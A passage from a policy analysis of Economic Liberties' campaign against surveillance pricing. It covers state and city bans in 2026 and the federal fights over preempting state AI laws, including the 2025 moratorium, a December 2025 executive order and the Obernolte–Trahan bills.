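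The Daily Economy's *‘Surveillance Pricing’ Is Just Pricing* argues that tailored prices help the poorest most and that banning them would raise prices and reduce choice. Speakers in a discussion published by The Capitol Forum grant that such arguments have merit for group discounts but deny that they apply to personalized prices. Their reply has some force. A seller that knows a buyer would pay at most $4 can charge exactly $4, so the buyer gets the product but the seller keeps all the gain. Buyers gain only if the seller underestimates what they would pay or a rival offers a lower price. LPE Project's *Surveillance Pricing* adds that sellers know far more about buyers than buyers know about sellers, which makes it harder for buyers to find a better offer.

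Real markets contain both kinds of buyer. Hepner cites a 2017 working paper by Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra, who ran pricing experiments at an online recruiting company. They found that personalized prices would leave customers as a whole worse off than the most profitable single price, though more than 60% of customers would pay less. He also cites Andrew Rhodes and Jidong Zhou, whose 2024 model shows that consumers can do badly when only some firms can personalize prices. He leaves out their finding that consumers gain when every firm can personalize prices and most people in the market buy from one of the firms, because firms then compete for each customer.

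The exemptions in the group's proposal address part of the economists' objection. The seller can still reach the $4 buyer with an advertised student discount if he is a student, but a ban may price him out if he is poor and belongs to no group that gets a discount.

Economic Liberties won't accept an exemption for personalized discounts because the seller in this example could post a price of $10, privately offer the $6 buyer $4 off, and collect the same $16.

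### Colorado, Maryland and the bans that followed

Maryland's legislature passed a bill with that exemption in April 2026. On April 14, Economic Liberties, Towards Justice and Tech Equity Action called on Governor Wes Moore to veto it. He signed it two weeks later, and it took effect on October 1. The law bars grocery delivery services and food retailers with stores of at least 15,000 square feet from using personal data to charge particular customers more, according to DLA Piper's *Maryland’s dynamic pricing crackdown* (2026).

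In *Gov. Wes Moore Claims Maryland Banned Surveillance Pricing for Groceries. It Didn't*, Hepner and Garofalo objected that a store could avoid the ban by getting a shopper's consent, calling the price a promotion, or putting it in a loyalty program or subscription. Shoppers could not sue under the new law, and Hepner and Garofalo thought it also weakened shoppers' rights under the state's existing Consumer Protection Act. Consumer Reports also found the final bill too weak. State delegate Lorig Charkoudian defended the changes, telling a local radio station that lawmakers had to walk "a very fine line" between discriminatory and harmless discounts, Grocery Dive reported.

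In Colorado, the group backed HB26-1210, which covered wages as well as prices and wasn't limited to groceries. To support the bill, Economic Liberties and the pollster Data for Progress surveyed 594 likely Colorado voters on April 2–5, 2026, with a margin of error of four points. *New Poll* (2026) describes the proposed policy as prohibiting companies from using surveillance data, including browsing history and location, "to determine what consumers pay or what workers earn". Respondents supported it 78% to 20%, with similar results across parties, and 76% thought a ban would help the state.

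This sponsor's poll measures support for an idea, not whether surveillance pricing harms anyone. Nearly three quarters of the respondents had heard little or nothing about the practice, so many were reacting to a description they had just been given. The press release's description of the policy also doesn't mention discounts. Hepner later quoted the 78% figure to the Senate without saying that the poll covered only Colorado, although the title in his footnote shows this.

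Colorado Governor Jared Polis vetoed the surveillance pricing bill on June 2 because he thought it was too broad and would prohibit discounts that customers enjoy. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which had testified for the bill, responded in *Colorado Governor Vetoes Surveillance Pricing Bill* (2026) that it exempted a long list of discounts. Both had a point. Judging by Hepner's account of the model, the bill allowed senior discounts and evenhanded loyalty programs but not private coupons tailored to one shopper, which many shoppers like. Garofalo said in *Gov. Polis’s Surveillance Pricing Veto Aligns with Big Tech* (2026) that the governor had sided with dominant corporations.

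New Jersey acted next. On July 23, Governor Mikie Sherrill signed a ban on surveillance pricing for groceries that covers data collected online and by cameras and sensors in stores, according to MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries* (2026). Twelve days later, Hepner told the Senate that no ban had yet become law. His testimony doesn't mention New Jersey; he may have missed the ban or thought it too weak to count.

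By then the group wanted broader restrictions than it had in 2025, when its report with Dubal and Teachout focused mainly on prices set for individuals and treated rewards for repeat purchases as generally harmless. *Five Corporate Loopholes Are Undermining Surveillance Pricing Bans* (2026) warned that companies could evade a ban on individual prices by sorting customers into small segments or varying rewards within a loyalty program. It also opposed banning only "higher" prices, since there may be no normal price to compare them with. These gaps are real, but closing them brings the ban closer to covering ordinary marketing, which makes Polis's objection harder to dismiss.

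Cities have since gone further than the grocery laws. Seattle's ban became law in October, and New York's city council passed one by 44 votes to 5 on November 12. The New York bill sets fines of up to $1,000 per violation and exempts transparent discounts and loyalty programs. In *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026), Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports, who worked on the bill, said that companies forced to change their pricing for the city may do so across the country. That could spread the ban's effects faster than state legislatures have, unless federal law preempts such bans first.

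## Federal preemption of state AI laws and relations with the Trump administration

State bans on surveillance pricing can last only if Congress lets states regulate AI. In 2025 the House voted to bar states from doing so for ten years.

### The ten-year moratorium

On May 14, 2025, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the moratorium as part of President Trump's budget bill. According to the R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, it would have barred states, cities and counties from enforcing laws that specifically targeted AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, which allows Congress to preempt state laws, and the moratorium would have specified which ones it preempted.

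The words "automated decision systems" mattered most to Economic Liberties. They could cover a landlord's rent software, an insurer's program for denying claims or a store's pricing algorithm, so the moratorium would probably have blocked most of the pricing laws the group was asking states to pass. Hepner made this point the same day in *House Republican Bill Would Block States from Protecting the Public Against AI* (2025), naming RealPage and UnitedHealth Group among the companies the moratorium would shield. The group also warned that the industry was trying to override state policies through international trade agreements. Its trade program, Rethink Trade, had counted nearly 50 targeted policies on AI and children's online safety, some passed and some only proposed.

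Five days later Economic Liberties and about 140 organizations in all signed a joint letter to Congress, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), which the National Consumer Law Center posted. They argued that a company could deliberately design a harmful algorithm and remain "unaccountable to lawmakers and the public". That goes too far if R Street read the text correctly, because ordinary laws against fraud and discrimination would still have applied. The signatories were more convincing when they argued that regulators need transparency rules to enforce those laws. For example, a job applicant who doesn't know that software rejected her will have trouble proving that it discriminated.

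The House passed the budget bill later in May. Senate rules require each part of such a bill to affect federal spending or revenue, so Senate Republicans tied the moratorium to federal funding. According to an op-ed published by Fox News, states that kept regulating AI would face limits on federal broadband funding.

Much of the resistance came from the right. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes 17 Republican governors and the conservative Heritage Foundation, along with a passage from Economic Liberties' May statement. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, led the effort to remove the moratorium, according to Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it.

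That margin overstates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, the moratorium's chief Senate sponsor, voted to remove it once he had lost. Republicans controlled the chamber, so Blackburn and the governors probably did more to defeat the moratorium than Economic Liberties and its fellow signatories did.

### The executive order of December 2025

*Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025) reports that by November 17, House Republican leaders were considering another attempt at preemption, this time through the annual defense bill. Trump supported the idea on social media the next day. State legislators and attorneys general objected again, and the bill that emerged on December 7 contained no preemption. Four days later, Trump signed an executive order instead.

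Garofalo, responding for Economic Liberties in *Trump Administration Attempts to Bully States on Behalf of Big Tech* (2025), said that an executive order "can't wipe out enacted state laws" and that this one was an attempt to intimidate states with lawsuits and threats to their funding. He urged states to fight it.

The text of the order, in the Federal Register (2025), largely supports his description. Trump gave his officials four main tools:

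- **Lawsuits.** The attorney general had 30 days to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws.
- **Broadband money.** The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose access to broadband funds not needed for building networks, as far as federal law allows.
- **Other grants.** Agencies had to consider whether they could withhold discretionary grants from states with such laws unless the states agreed not to enforce them.
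- **Federal standards.** The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. The FTC had to explain when its existing ban on deceptive practices already did so.

None of these repeals a state law. Trump also told his advisers to draft legislation that would preempt state laws, which he wouldn't have needed if the order could preempt them.

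Garofalo's statement did not mention the fourth tool, which has since become important. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the FTC voted 2–0 on July 1, 2026, to seek comment on a policy statement. Under that statement, federal law would implicitly preempt laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement does not bind courts the way a statute does, but a company accused of breaking a state law could cite it in its defense.

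Colorado was the first test of the threat to sue. Its 2024 law required companies to take steps against discrimination by algorithms used in areas such as mortgage lending, student admissions and hiring. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to invalidate the law on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on April 24. This was apparently the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026).

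The department based its case on equal protection rather than preemption. It argued that Colorado violated this constitutional guarantee by making companies prevent unintentional disparities between groups while exempting algorithms designed to increase diversity. It could have made that argument without an executive order.

No judge had ruled on Colorado's AI law when Governor Polis signed a replacement on May 14. The new law relies mainly on notices to the people affected, and EPIC complained that it dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". This looks a lot like the intimidation Garofalo had predicted, but the lawsuits don't fully explain it, since Colorado legislators were already trying to amend and delay the law when xAI sued.

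The threats seem to have had less effect elsewhere. Maryland, New Jersey and New York City restricted surveillance pricing after Trump signed the order. As of late November 2026, neither the task force nor the FTC's theory had produced a court ruling against a state AI law.

### Whether state laws hurt small companies most

The main argument for preemption is that a patchwork of state laws meant to restrain large companies could protect them from competition, which should make neo-Brandeisians uncomfortable. Finding out what a new law requires and documenting compliance can cost a ten-person start-up nearly as much as it costs Google. If 50 states write 50 different laws, the start-up faces that expense repeatedly, without Google's billions of dollars in revenue to spread it over.

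Trump's order makes this argument, warning that a patchwork of state laws is hardest on start-ups. In January 2026, a coalition of groups that favor preemption asked Congress to suspend certain state AI laws while it worked out a lasting national framework (Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026)). Even Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), which signed the May letter against the moratorium, acknowledged that preemption would in principle spare small firms high compliance costs and give businesses more consistent rules.

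The strength of the argument depends on the law. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act concern the most advanced models, which very few companies can afford to build, so a start-up that rents a model from OpenAI has little to fear from them. Colorado's original law was much broader because it also covered companies that used AI to make decisions about people. Pricing laws fall in between. Maryland exempts small food shops, but a small company selling pricing software to grocers in Maryland, New Jersey and New York City would have to design its product around three sets of rules.

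Opponents of preemption have been inconsistent about how many state AI rules there are. In 2025, 40 state attorneys general warned that the moratorium would affect hundreds of existing and pending laws, while Economic Liberties spoke of dozens. A year later, the group signed a letter saying that states had passed an "exceedingly small number" of regulatory bills and had deliberately harmonized them. The counts differ partly because the larger figure includes bills that never passed and laws on subjects like government purchasing, though a company trying to follow the law still has to check all of them.

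Preemption usually takes away state protections before Congress has agreed on any of its own. The 2025 moratorium contained no substitute for the state rules it would have suspended, and both Heritage and Economic Liberties objected to this. A "temporary" suspension also gives companies that like it a reason to keep Congress from ever passing a national framework.

Many opponents, including the signatories of the June 2026 letter, would accept a federal floor of minimum standards that states could exceed. A floor would address the lack of protections but not the patchwork of state laws, because a start-up would still have to check what each state had added. Only a ceiling, which forbids states to go further, gives companies a single set of rules, but it also limits people in every state to whatever protection Congress was able to pass.

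### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have suspended certain state AI laws for three years. In exchange, the largest developers would have had to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside audits, or face penalties (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026)).

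Economic Liberties signed *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a June 18 letter that the advocacy group Demand Progress organized and more than 130 groups joined. The signatories liked some of the draft bill, including the transparency rules, but thought Congress should pass those parts without preempting state AI laws.

The signatories mainly objected to the line the sponsors drew between developing AI, which states could not regulate, and deploying it, which they could. They argued that companies make a model refuse to help with a bioweapon mostly through training, which is part of development. A company could therefore challenge almost any rule about what a model must not do by arguing that it regulates development. The company might lose in court, but a state attorney general with a small budget might not bring the case at all.

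This argument is strong for laws that govern a model's behavior, but it applies less well to Economic Liberties' pricing campaigns, since a state can forbid a grocer from charging one shopper more than another without telling anyone how to train a model. A software vendor like RealPage might still claim to be a developer, and the state would have to pay lawyers to answer that claim. Even so, the draft threatened the group's state program much less than the 2025 moratorium had.

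Other critics included more than 200 state legislators (104 Democrats and 98 Republicans), who asked Congress to remove the preemption, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal plan yet for the safety of advanced AI but judged that its sweeping preemption, as written, would do more harm than good.

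In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which reworks part of the draft. It would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still apply their general laws, protect minors and regulate businesses that use AI. That last exception would probably protect most bans on surveillance pricing.

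The changes won over some of the critics. In *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Bullock called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he still wanted some fixes. Public Knowledge, which had signed the May 2025 letter with Economic Liberties, also praised the bill. Economic Liberties is not known to have taken a position on it, and its objections to the June draft don't show where it stands, because much of what it objected to has been removed.

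The House had not passed the FRONTIER Act by late November 2026. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Unpassed bills expire when the new Congress meets in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a House that Democrats control.

On November 19, Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which state laws stronger than the federal one would survive. This moves her toward what opponents of preemption asked for. Someone would still have to decide which laws are stronger, which is hard when one state requires better audits and another requires faster reporting. Democrats may also prefer a bill of their own. Trump, who wants one national standard, would have to sign a law that lets states keep adding to it.

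### Working with the right

Some conservatives were on the same side as Economic Liberties in the preemption fight, and the group has sought conservative allies on other issues. It supports a bill from Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, that would break up health care conglomerates. Neo-Brandeisians favor structural remedies of this kind, and Hawley's support makes the idea harder to dismiss as a project of the left.

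But conservatives who dislike large technology companies often do so for different reasons. Many object to what they see as bias or censorship, and they can raise the same objection to state regulation. In his order, Trump accuses states of forcing companies to build ideological bias into their models, and the Justice Department attacked Colorado's law as "woke DEI ideology". JD Vance praised Lina Khan's work at the FTC when he was a senator, but as vice president he has argued for preemption, saying that "progressive" states would otherwise control the future of AI.

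The group's dealings with Trump's antitrust officials have been just as uneven. Gail Slater, a former adviser to Vance, took over the Justice Department's Antitrust Division in March 2025. Two months later, in a statement against the moratorium, Hepner cited the department's support for efforts against algorithmic price-fixing and warned that Congress was about to undercut them. In July, the department fired two of Slater's deputies after a dispute over its settlement of a merger case against Hewlett Packard Enterprise. When the administration forced Slater out in February 2026, Economic Liberties defended her office.

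At the FTC, Andrew Ferguson kept the merger guidelines that Khan's agency had written with the Justice Department, preserving an important part of the neo-Brandeisian program. He also defended Trump's power to fire the commission's Democrats. One of the Democrats Trump fired, Bedoya, is now the group's senior adviser.

Slater's removal is the clearest evidence that it would have been a mistake to trust these officials to carry on regardless of what the White House wanted. Supporting particular cases was less risky. The Justice Department kept pursuing a ban on Google's default payments after she left, so Economic Liberties could back the department against Google while opposing its intervention in Colorado. Personnel changes in Washington matter less to the group when a state attorney general can enforce a state law, provided that Congress leaves the law in place.
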